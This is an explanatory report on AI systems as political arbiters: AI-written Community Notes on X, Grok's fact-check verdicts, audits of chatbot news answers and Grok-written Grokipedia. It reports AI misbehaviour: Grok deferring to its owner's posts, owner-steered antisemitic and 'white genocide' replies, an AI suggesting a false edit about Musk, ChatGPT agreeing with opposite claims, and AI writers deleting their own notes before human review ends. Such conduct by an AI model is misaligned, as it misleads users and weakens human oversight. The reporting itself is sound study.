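The prediction model learns from past results, and past notes on elections have tended to fail, so it could learn to avoid the posts that most divide the camps without anyone intending that. The quota adds to the pressure, because a writer that attempts hard political corrections will have a lower hit rate and can post fewer notes. R Street's figures show that AI notes on politics get through, but can't show which political posts the machines passed over. Miller and colleagues break down the visible notes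 by topic, not by the politics of the people corrected.

Raters can only vote on the notes they are shown. If an AI writer produced accurate notes but only about one party's falsehoods, raters from both parties might honestly approve every one, and the overall result would still be biased. Human contributors could correct this by writing about the other party, provided enough of them kept contributing.

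### Volunteers are leaving

Human writers had begun to leave before AI started writing notes. Indicator reported that 67% of people who wrote their first note in January 2024 wrote another within four months, compared with 54% of those who started in February 2025. Having a first note published made people about 5% more likely to write again, but the share of notes that X published had also been falling. If AI notes take up raters' time and leave more human notes waiting, they could well speed up the loss of human writers.

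X sees AI writing as adding to human work. R Street's data offer some support, since people kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output rose sharply. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes shown each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

Based on the same figures, the number of human-written notes shown to the public has probably fallen by at least a tenth. For every 100 notes a day X showed before AI writers joined, it now shows 186. If the Community Writer still accounts for 52% of them, as it did in June, about 89 come from other writers, some of which are also AI accounts.

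Miller and colleagues also found that AI had written all the proposed notes on 42% of posts with a visible note. They infer that people saw no need to offer an alternative. That may be right, but the figure would be the same if people had stopped looking.

Since February 2026, X has tried to keep people involved in the writing by letting contributors rate and suggest changes to "collaborative notes" drafted by Grok. De and colleagues found that revision made these notes better, but only 1.8% reached helpful status. The median note had five raters, and those raters were more polarised than usual. About 5% of the suggestions objected to the use of AI at all. A language model selects which suggestions to adopt, and it adopted 4% of those objections.

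### How much do the raters still decide?

People with different views still have to approve every note X shows, and their ratings do stop mistakes. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found AI notes that treated Donald Trump as a private citizen during his second term as president, and raters kept them from appearing. On this evidence, Li and colleagues' claim holds up fairly well for individual notes.

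But a note can have influence without raters' approval. In October 2025, a bot called zesty walnut grackle proposed a note falsely saying that MSNBC's new video of a large protest in Boston dated from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it, which he later deleted, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. The bot eventually admitted the error. People had apparently treated the draft as a community verdict because it looked like one.

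Software now also acts on predictions of what raters will decide. Every minute, the Community Writer checks the ratings on its proposed notes and deletes those it expects to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Miller and colleagues defend this as a way to save volunteers' scarce time. In June, the Community Writer's notes used only 22% of all ratings, and each received on average about 40% as many ratings as a note by anyone else. But a deleted note can't persuade people who haven't yet seen it. If the designers are right that human evaluation gives a note its authority, early deletion saves some of that time by cutting short the process that could have given the note authority.

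Raters may also be using AI. Nobody seems to have measured how often they ask a chatbot before they vote, but 2.6% of the human notes in Li and Bakker's test linked to Grok as a source. Li and colleagues want to give raters AI assistants, perhaps with one model arguing against a note and another arguing for it. That could help raters catch errors they would otherwise miss.

Raters' use of chatbots could also change what agreement between the camps means. One camp rated the example note 0.9 and the other rated it 0.1. If half the raters in each camp ask the same chatbot and mark the note helpful on its advice, the averages rise to 0.95 and 0.55. The note's helpfulness rises from 0.2 to 0.45, and X shows it. If the chatbot was right, X has shown a true correction that one camp would otherwise have blocked. But the algorithm would record agreement between two political camps when much of it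 was agreement with one company's model.

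## What happens when people ask a company's chatbot who is right?

An X user who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?" and get an answer from X's own chatbot, usually within about a minute, without waiting for raters to agree on a correction. Anyone who opens the thread can read the answer. xAI, a forerunner of today's SpaceXAI, launched Grok in November 2023 and opened it to non-paying users in December 2024, according to DW. Since March 2025, people have been able to tag it in a conversation to get a reply.

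People use Grok for more than fact-checking. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled 169,137 exchanges from the first three months. Users wanted Grok to verify a claim in 17.8% of them and requested general information in 36.6%. Politics came up in 38%. Most replies reached only small audiences, so a typical verdict is closer to an answer given to one person than to a published fact-check, and Grok's influence comes from the number of answers it gives.

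### From a tag to a verdict

Grok receives the post and the question, and can search X and the web. It combines what it retrieves with what it learned in training to write a reply, which is usually short. Standing instructions from its owner, which don't appear in the thread, can affect what it searches for, which sources it relies on and how it words the reply.

Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 for *Fact-check?*. The median reply time was 59 seconds. Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% offered no evidence. A reader who distrusted the chatbot couldn't retrace about seven in ten of these rulings from the reply alone.

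Grok's true-or-false verdicts on posts were "true" 51.4% of the time. These confirmations are useful because Community Notes can't publicly confirm that a doubted post is accurate. But a mistaken "true" endorses a falsehood rather than just leaving it uncorrected, as a missing note would. Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. Indicator describes an estimate by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok arrived.

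The chatbot's owner can change the result at every step, because it trains the model, writes its instructions, runs the search over X's own posts and can delete a reply afterwards. It also decides who may ask, and at busy times only paying subscribers now get an answer. That limit didn't exist when the users Wack and Warren studied made their requests. Users needn't agree to any of these changes, and they normally couldn't tell from a reply that anything had changed.

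### Who asks which bot

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, gathered 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival company's bot, between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events. (A revision in September 2026 puts the number at 1,555,275.)

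People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to challenge posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters have produced the same pattern in earlier research.

That could mean that Republican accounts post more falsehoods, or that all these judges share a bias. Grok's owner is an unlikely source of anti-Republican bias, since Elon Musk has spent more than $445 million supporting Republican candidates, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). But the two bots could share a bias, as panels of AI judges do. The figures cover only posts that somebody chose to challenge, so they don't measure how often either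 party's supporters post falsehoods overall.

On posts that both bots rated, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. If each claim had a right answer, at least one bot was wrong each time this happened, so their average error rate across all the posts both rated was at least 6.8%. It may be much higher, because both bots could also be wrong about the same claim. A user who dislikes one bot's verdict has roughly a one in seven chance of getting the opposite verdict from the other.

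Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's ratings agreed with the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Ratings from the versions of Grok that developers access directly, outside X, agreed with the fact-checkers' more often, at a rate not significantly different from that among the fact-checkers themselves. So how a company sets up its bot may matter as much as the model behind it.

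The September 2026 revision used 188 posts, each rated by three hired fact-checkers. Wack and Warren report that Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, against 59.3% among the fact-checkers themselves. That sounds like parity, but a bot could do much better. Suppose that at least two of the three always agreed, and that all three agreed on a share *u* of the posts. Two fact-checkers picked at random agree on every unanimous post and on a third of the others, so

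*u* + (1 − *u*)/3 = 0.593,

which gives *u* = 0.39. A bot that always gave the majority verdict would match an individual fact-checker on all of the unanimous posts and two-thirds of the rest, or about 80% overall. Grok-3 was no more out of line than a typical fact-checker, but it was well short of what a panel of three could achieve.

### Does the bot's name matter?

In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants knew which bot had written the fact-check, responses to Grok, but not to Perplexity, split along party lines.

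How legitimate Grok's rulings seemed depended partly on the name attached to them. Readers can't judge the evidence for a particular claim from the name, but they can reasonably treat it as a clue to who could have influenced the answer. Hiding the name might make the corrections work better, but it would withhold information that people have good reason to want.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whom AI fact-checks persuade. A two-country study found that they worked mostly on progressives (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026). *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) found that they could do more than traditional methods to keep Republicans from engaging with political misinformation. The two studies used different posts and comparisons, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but they give no firm basis for expecting either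 political side to be more receptive.

### What curated evidence adds

A chatbot's verdict depends heavily on the information it finds. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already rated. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that they lacked information.

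The study scored the models by macro F1, which is the average of a model's F1 scores on the six labels. The F1 score for a label combines how often the model was right when it used the label with the share of claims deserving the label that received it. A perfect model gets 1, and random guessing gets at most about 0.17.

Standard models working from memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Reasoning modes added only 0.06 on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a page. DeVerna and colleagues then built a database of PolitiFact article summaries and gave the models the most relevant ones for each claim. Scores rose by 233% on average, and the best reached 0.90.

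Stanford University's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* concludes that the key to better performance is curated evidence rather than smarter models. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because a model could score well by copying PolitiFact's verdict. Each summary in the curated evidence ended with that verdict, and the summary for the claim being tested was among the top six results 98% of the time. Web search offered a similar shortcut, since the search version of GPT-4o linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. Finding and repeating a professional's verdict is useful, but it's weak evidence of how a model would rule on a claim that nobody has checked.

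The low scores without help also exaggerate the models' weakness. A model that labels a "Pants on Fire" claim merely "False" loses points, though both labels mean the claim is untrue. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even GPT-3 got nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims right when the only labels were true and false. Current models are much stronger than any of the 15 tested.

Using a curated database also shifts much of the authority to the people who compile it. If it contains only PolitiFact's articles, the chatbot restates PolitiFact's rulings, and someone who rejects PolitiFact has no more reason to accept them from the chatbot.

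The sources the search models cited leaned left. They came overwhelmingly from sites that NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, considers credible, and the lean remained after the researchers removed PolitiFact. The models might favour left-leaning sources, or the search tools might rank them higher. Accurate sites might also happen to lean left, in which case a search for accuracy would produce a left-leaning list.

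The measure of political lean is based on which party's supporters shared links to each site on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, so it describes a site's audience and not its content. Fact-checking sites could also have moved left on this scale if conservatives stopped linking to them because fact-checks often went against conservatives, even if the sites' content stayed the same. Still, a conservative reader would see a ruling that rests on outlets conservatives rarely cite, which makes the ruling harder to justify by reasons that reader already accepts.

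### Grok in the 2026 Iran war

Chatbots have the most trouble verifying claims when professionals haven't yet published anything they can copy. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) wrote that tens of thousands of X users ask Grok for a fact-check every day, and called this a particularly bad idea during breaking news. Grok had confidently spread false claims about the Bondi Beach attack and US strikes on Iran, among other events, and X's head of product had publicly corrected it. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from June 2025 and found that Grok had given conflicting verdicts.

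When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, a missile struck a girls' primary school in Minab, killing 160 children and five staff. Users asked Grok about videos from the site, and it said they showed a 2014 school attack in Peshawar, Pakistan. It said photographs of the victims' graves were from Jakarta, then gave a different explanation when others asked. These examples come from *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, a review by the Persian-language fact-checking organisation Factnameh. Grok also described an AI-generated video of missiles falling on Israel as real, and footage of an old Israeli strike in Gaza as recent footage from Tehran.

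Factnameh reports that Grok gave inconsistent answers in Persian and English, though its most detailed example compares English with Arabic. When asked about the fake missile video in English, Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date. When asked in Arabic, it linked the video to Gaza. Both answers were wrong. Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media-literacy project MediaWise, told Factnameh that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words of the question, so changing the language can change the answer.

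Factnameh collected these examples because they were errors, so they can't show how often Grok was wrong. *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI*, by ASL19, the group behind Factnameh, has the opposite slant because it looked only at replies in which Grok mentioned Factnameh. There were three such replies on the day before the war, 147 on its first day and 560 by the ceasefire on 8 April, in 17 languages. Many correctly placed the Minab footage at the school, citing Factnameh's checks.

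Grok therefore gave both right and wrong answers about the same massacre. The most likely explanation is that some replies drew on a professional fact-check and others didn't, because it hadn't been published yet or Grok's search didn't find it. Since February 2026, reporters at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact have deliberately put claims to Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT just before publishing their own articles. This is a harder test because the chatbots can't draw on those articles. The reporters found multiple errors, including some about images from the Iran war, and Grok was not the only chatbot to make them.

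### When the owner changes the arbiter

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said somebody had changed the bot's instructions without authorisation, and it promised to publish them.

Two months later, after an intentional update by xAI to make Grok less politically correct, the chatbot posted antisemitic material and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025). xAI apologised and reversed the change. It blamed a faulty update to the software around the model, saying the update was live for about 16 hours and led the bot to echo users' extremist posts. The company also deleted Grok's replies from the period, according to the Ukrainian site Hvylya. Deleting them limited the harm but also removed the record outsiders would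 need to check xAI's explanation.

The same month, the AI researcher Simon Willison found that Grok was looking up Musk's posts before it answered controversial questions. xAI said the model, having no opinions of its own, had inferred that it should look for its company's, and xAI rewrote the instructions to stop this. If that account is right, Grok consulted its owner's views without anyone ordering it to. Even though a model holds no bets, its answers can still follow the views of someone with a large interest in the question.

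Overall, Grok's verdicts in 2025 don't look like Musk's opinions. It rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats', and it agreed with fact-checkers about as much as Perplexity did. In March 2026, Mantzarlis found that Grok still relied on sources Musk has disparaged, such as Wikipedia and Reuters.

### Can evidence restrain a steered model?

The philosopher Dan Williams argues, in an essay summarised by Hvylya, that Musk is unlikely to succeed in building a capable propaganda chatbot. It's hard to make a system that spreads conspiracy theories but is still reliable across a vast range of topics. AI companies also compete for large, politically varied audiences, and users would abandon a chatbot that kept misleading them. Williams cites July 2025, when an attempt to shift Grok's politics broke it so obviously that xAI had to retreat. He concedes that the constraint may not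 last.

The market part of this argument is weaker than the technical part. Renault and colleagues found that Republican users already favoured Grok and Democratic users favoured Perplexity. A company whose customers mostly support one party could lose more of them by contradicting their views than by misleading them. Customers also judge a chatbot mainly on things they can check, such as whether its code runs, and may never discover that it misled them about a distant war.

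The contrary reading is that any verdict can change overnight without notice, whatever the long-run average accuracy. Both readings fit the 2025 record. Sixteen hours is about 0.3% of the period that Renault and colleagues studied, so if requests arrived at a steady rate, Grok's overall accuracy would have fallen by at most about 0.3 percentage points even if every verdict in those hours was false. That drop would barely show in an annual audit, but 16 hours is long enough to cover an election night.

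A chatbot that denies a well-documented troop movement will soon embarrass the company that owns it. But one instructed to prefer official sources, or to read "invasion" narrowly, can favour one side for years without stating anything demonstrably false. This would be much harder to detect than the crude steering that led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler", which was widely noticed.

### What changed in late 2026

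An October 2026 test suggests that Grok's search now pulls its political answers to the right. The research team Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 US races, three times each, and told them to name one candidate. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the counts. When the models picked a major-party candidate, Grok chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038 answers (91.7%) and GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 (97.4%). Grok refused 375 times and GPT 313 times.

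The test is more useful for finding where a chatbot's political lean comes from. It doesn't measure accuracy, because no fact could settle whom to vote for. With search switched off in 30 races, GPT still chose the Democrat 24 times, while Grok refused 27 times and chose the Democrat in the other three. Begeek reports that Grok's searches had led it to a conservative Christian voting guide in 39% of answers and to the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Parikh concluded that GPT's choice was largely fixed in its trained weights, while Grok's depended on its search terms and sources.

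An owner can change search settings much faster than it can retrain a model. Convovo also found that requests to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens (word fragments), or roughly 900 words, that the researchers could neither see nor remove. This hidden text could be political instructions or routine directions for using the search tool. xAI promised in 2025 to publish Grok's instructions, but that is of limited use if outsiders can't check the published version against what the model receives.

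A year earlier, Grok had apparently leaned the other way. On 4 November 2025, the conservative site PJ Media (2025) complained that Grok recommended voting Democratic when people showed it sample ballots from Virginia and California. A few screenshots aren't comparable with Convovo's test, which also asked a different question. But if the reversal is real, nobody outside the company can say whether anyone intended it.

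The result also depends on which version of a chatbot people use. Both companies' consumer apps refused to answer Convovo's question, and OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect how people normally use ChatGPT, which it says is objective by default. Parikh replied that simple prompts had got the apps to answer, with similar results. The comparisons of Grok with fact-checkers cover Grok-3 or the bot as it ran in 2025, so they don't show how Grok 4.7 compares.

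Suspicion of chatbot owners now extends well beyond Musk's critics. Vice President JD Vance has said that the people building AI will push their politics into every answer. In the opinion piece *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, Molloy (2026) objects that Musk is the only owner caught doing it.

Chatbots can also be inaccurate for reasons other than political lean. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested chatbots on practical questions about voting in the United States, such as deadlines and proof of identity. GPT-5.5 gave accurate, specific and complete answers 89% of the time, against 66% for Grok 4.3. But the figure was only 64% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 63% for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an owner's politics can't be the main reason for the failures. About 12% of all the answers could have seriously misled a voter,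 and two gave the wrong date for election day.

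## What do AI summaries decide when they describe a contested event?

Many people get political news from an AI system without asking it for a verdict. They ask what happened and read the paragraph that a chatbot writes or a search engine puts above its links. One in five Britons now uses AI to access news, according to a survey by the regulator Ofcom (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million public chatbot conversations. People wanted information, drafts or help with documents far more often than they stated an opinion.

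A person or an AI summarizing a contested event has to choose which sources and words to use, and those choices can favour one camp, even though the summary carries no label such as "true" or "false" and nobody gets paid because of it.

### From a question to a paragraph

An AI summary system typically turns a user's question into search queries, retrieves and ranks pages, and passes the top ones to a language model, which merges them into one text, usually with links. If the pages conflict, the model has to pick one account, report both or write something vague enough to fit either.

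In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately six chatbots with web search answered questions about fresh news. Over two weeks in February, they wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC reporting in six languages. Four of the chatbots got more than 90% right, whereas the best systems got roughly 60% on a similar test in 2022. In a one-day trial without answer options, which is closer to how people ask questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points.

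More than 70% of the errors came from the search, which either found nothing relevant or found a page on the same subject with different details. When the system found a correct source, the model almost always got the answer right.

The chatbots also drew on different sources when asked about the same events. Grok 4 credited BBC articles in 28.5% of its answers and Claude never did, probably in part because the BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site. For questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. One BBC Hindi article said Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the models relied on English pages that gave 10–12%. A licensing dispute or a search ranking can therefore determine whose account people read without their being able to tell.

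### Two true accounts of one raid

Suppose someone asks what happened in Caracas on 3 January 2026. Either of these answers would be literally true:

- US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife at their home.
- US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, who had stayed in power after tally sheets showed that he had lost the 2024 election.

The first answer uses the title Maduro received under the electoral council's result but leaves out the dispute over that result. The second omits the title and relies on the opposition's tally sheets. It also doesn't mention his wife or that soldiers took the couple from their home. A fact-checker would have to pass both answers, even though someone who read only the first would probably picture a foreign army abducting a head of state, and someone who read only the second would picture the removal of a usurper.

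Attributing claims to the people who make them doesn't solve the problem. "The opposition says its tally sheets show that Maduro lost" is true, but it gives the same weight to a well-documented finding as to an official result released without documents. The effect is worse when one side is lying. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) recounts that Russia shelled the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a thousand-year-old monastery, in June 2026, and Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine. A summary saying only that shells hit the monastery and some accounts blamed Ukraine would contain no false statement but would badly mislead readers.

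The writer also has to decide when a developing story is settled. In mid-June, "the United States and Iran have agreed to end their war permanently" was a fair summary of what both governments had announced. Three weeks later, American strikes had resumed. Publishing a correction also doesn't correct every system at once. When Full Fact repeated its questions after publishing its own articles, Grok and one Gemini model had stopped treating AI-generated images of Earth as real, but two other Gemini models hadn't. Grok also dropped a false claim about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but made a new one.

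### Three audits, three kinds of failure

The best-known audit of AI news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages, and found a significant problem in 45%. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

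So 45% isn't the share of answers that were false. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since the assistants use their journalism and the EBU is campaigning for AI companies to be held accountable for accuracy. The EBU wanted to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures in July.

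NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) measures only how often chatbots repeat known false claims. In January, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten provably false claims circulating online, and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. Because NewsGuard builds its prompts around falsehoods, this figure does not estimate the chance that an ordinary answer about politics is wrong.

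Newer chatbots seem to resist propaganda better. In August, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery, and every chatbot recognized the premise as false. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots debunked most of the other falsehoods too, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse. This is a concern because people see those summaries without choosing to consult an AI.

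Suzgun and colleagues got a much worse result with questions that contained a false premise. They changed one detail in each question, for instance by asking about the survivors of an avalanche when the article had described the victims. The accuracy of four chatbots fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. The two findings are compatible because a search can usually find published corrections of a famous falsehood, but nobody has published a correction of one user's slip of memory. The second test was small, though, with 100 English questions per model.

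### Forum AI's test of 3,136 questions

In the largest test of political answers, Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, put 3,136 questions to four chatbots in May 2026. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error, according to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that the figure was nearly 36% for questions about elections. Forum AI also reported that 90% of election answers failed, but that figure counts political slant and poor choice of sources as well as factual errors.

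One error was a wrong number. Gemini's output had premiums for some health insurance in Arkansas rising by 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%. Another error was closer to the choice between the two accounts of the raid. Grok's output stated that US assessments had found no effective Iranian navy or air force left, when public reports had described Iran's forces as degraded, and somebody has to decide how degraded a navy must be before it stops being effective.

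Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, give the details. (One of the five authors is Andrew Hall, who proposed letting language models settle prediction markets.)

| Chatbot | Answers with a false claim | Claims per answer | Claims judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 8.9% | 13.9 | 0.85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 11.5 | 3.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 17.0 | 4.30% |
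| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 19.0 | 3.62% |

For every chatbot, more than 95% of claims passed. Grok had a lower rate of false claims than Claude but more answers with an error, because it made more claims per answer. A company could improve its score in the first column just by making its chatbot write less. All four companies have since released newer models, so the table is better evidence about how to measure errors than about how often people encounter them now.

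Forum AI also tested for slant, and almost a quarter of answers failed. It prompted the chatbots with two opposite claims, that voter ID laws protect democracy and that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with both, Grok took the right-wing position both times, and Claude and Gemini engaged with each claim without endorsing it. ChatGPT's behaviour is arguably the hardest to notice, because users on either side are told they are right.

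Auditors have to make contestable choices of their own. Forum AI marks answers down for citing state-controlled media, and it puts Al Jazeera in that category but not the BBC. There are reasons for this classification, but many people in the Middle East would classify the two differently.

### What counts as an error?

Forum AI used AI judges because checking every claim by hand would have cost too much. Senior journalists, officials and other experts helped write the standards, specialists applied them to a sample, and Forum AI tuned the judges to match the specialists. It then published how often the specialists agreed with each other, which makes its error rates much easier to assess.

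On whether a claim was true, they agreed only moderately. Their score on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce, was 0.39. About 20% of the claims in that test were false. If the specialists called about that share false, then when one of them did so, the chance that another agreed was roughly

0.2 + 0.39 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.51.

A second expert would have confirmed only about half of the errors the first found. The experts agreed far more on whether an answer was neutral (0.72), although most people would expect that to be the harder question.

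Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to judge claims. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could agree on which governments had said so and still differ on whether that was enough for "most". Forum AI's rule was to call a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and to pass doubtful ones. This put the burden of proof on showing that a claim was false. Failing doubtful claims instead would have produced a higher error rate from the same answers.

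The AI judge was stricter than the specialists. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had flagged and the specialists had passed, and found that the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in 60% of cases. One answer, for example, said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. Wilde and colleagues estimated that about 85% of all the judge's flags, including those the specialists had agreed with, were correct or defensible.

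These two figures imply that the specialists agreed with about 62% of the judge's flags, that another 23% were right after all or arguable, and that 15% were plainly wrong. If the same proportions held for the election questions and each faulty answer had one flagged claim, dropping the plainly wrong flags would reduce the 36% error rate to about 31%, and also dropping the arguable ones would reduce it to about 23%. Counting errors that the judge missed would raise it again.

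Another reason for caution about the ranking is that the judge that checked claims ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 ranked first. The judge could search the web, which should have helped, but models tend to make the same mistakes, so it may have missed some falsehoods that another company's model would have caught.

An error rate for political answers is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports who judged the claims, how often the judges agreed and how doubtful claims were handled. The gap between 9% and 43% is probably too wide to come from disputed claims alone, but a change of judges could easily explain a fall from 36% to 31% between two audits.

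### An encyclopedia written by Grok

Grokipedia, which xAI launched in October 2025, is an online encyclopedia with more than six million articles drafted by Grok. The articles stay public, whereas a chatbot's answer usually reaches one person and is then forgotten. Elon Musk promised that Grokipedia would remedy what he considers Wikipedia's left-wing bias, but *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that many of the first articles closely followed Wikipedia and some copied passages word for word. Grokipedia also accepted sources that Wikipedia's editors avoid as unreliable.

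A study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026 compared nearly 18,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited English articles with their Grokipedia versions. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026), Grok had extensively rewritten 66% of them. Both encyclopedias cited mostly left-leaning news outlets, but Grokipedia's sources were further right on religion, history, literature and art. An earlier version of the study, Yasseri and Mohammadi's *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (2025), reported 21 references per thousand words on Grokipedia and 35 on Wikipedia. Political articles were among the most heavily rewritten, but not among those whose sources had moved furthest right.

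*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) compared how the two encyclopedias cover US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, and found that they tell largely the same story about who did what to whom. The main difference is that Grokipedia's language is more moralising and focuses more on conflict. A count of factual errors would miss that difference, as it would with the two accounts of the raid. The study measured wording and sources, so it can't show which encyclopedia is more accurate. It also can't show whether anyone at xAI intended the difference in language, because the company hasn't published Grokipedia's prompts.

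Readers can only suggest changes to Grokipedia, by highlighting a passage, and Grok decides whether to make them. In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, the journalist Charlie Savage (2026) found that his entry included criticism based on articles that didn't exist and episodes that never happened. A volunteer who had suggested more than 100 edits told him that the way to fix an entry is to cite sources and try to persuade the AI.

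For a while, the median suggested edit got a decision in about three minutes, and Grok accepted 70% of those from humans, according to the Tow Center. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reported that by early 2026 Grok itself was making more than three-quarters of the suggestions. One suggestion, made a day after the release of Jeffrey Epstein files that mentioned Musk several times, would have added to his entry that he had never been mentioned in the files.

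DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined more than 34,000 pages in the summer and found that Grokipedia had not accepted or rejected any suggested edits since late April. About 13,000 suggestions were waiting, including requests to add that SpaceX had gone public in June. The log of past decisions had also become unreliable. After an apparent mass rewrite in March, it listed many accepted suggestions as rejected, even where the article still contained the change.

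### Why Wikipedia can be argued with

Someone who thinks a Wikipedia article uses the wrong verb for the raid on Caracas can open its edit history, see who chose the verb and when, and read any argument about it on the article's talk page. They can join the argument, and other editors will respond. Few readers do this, but a suspicious journalist or a member of the losing side can, which gives everyone else some reason to trust the result.

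Wikipedia's openness doesn't make it neutral. Research reviewed in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) connects its biases to editors who are disproportionately Western, young, white and male, and a determined group can wear down its opponents on a talk page. Still, outsiders can find and document these problems because the record is public. On Grokipedia, the same model writes the text and reviews requests to change it, and it appears to have reviewed none since April.

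Grokipedia's errors can also spread through AI answers. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 count of roughly 356,000 citations to Grokipedia in these answers, most often from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. That is a small number compared with Wikipedia's total of about 25 million, but people who read those answers are one step further from anyone who could correct the entry.

### Do readers click through?

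AI summaries can act as rulings even though they come with links that anyone can check, because most users rely on the summary alone. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through. The share of answers that anyone checks is probably even lower, since people who click occasionally may also say yes.

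The links also affect readers who never open them. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey which found that trust in an AI answer depends on which news brands it names. Publishers have an obvious interest in that conclusion. If it is right, a newspaper's reputation can lead readers to trust a paragraph that its editors have never seen. Links are also a poor guide to accuracy. In the test on BBC news, GPT-5 gave at least one link in 98% of its answers but came fifth out of six for accuracy.

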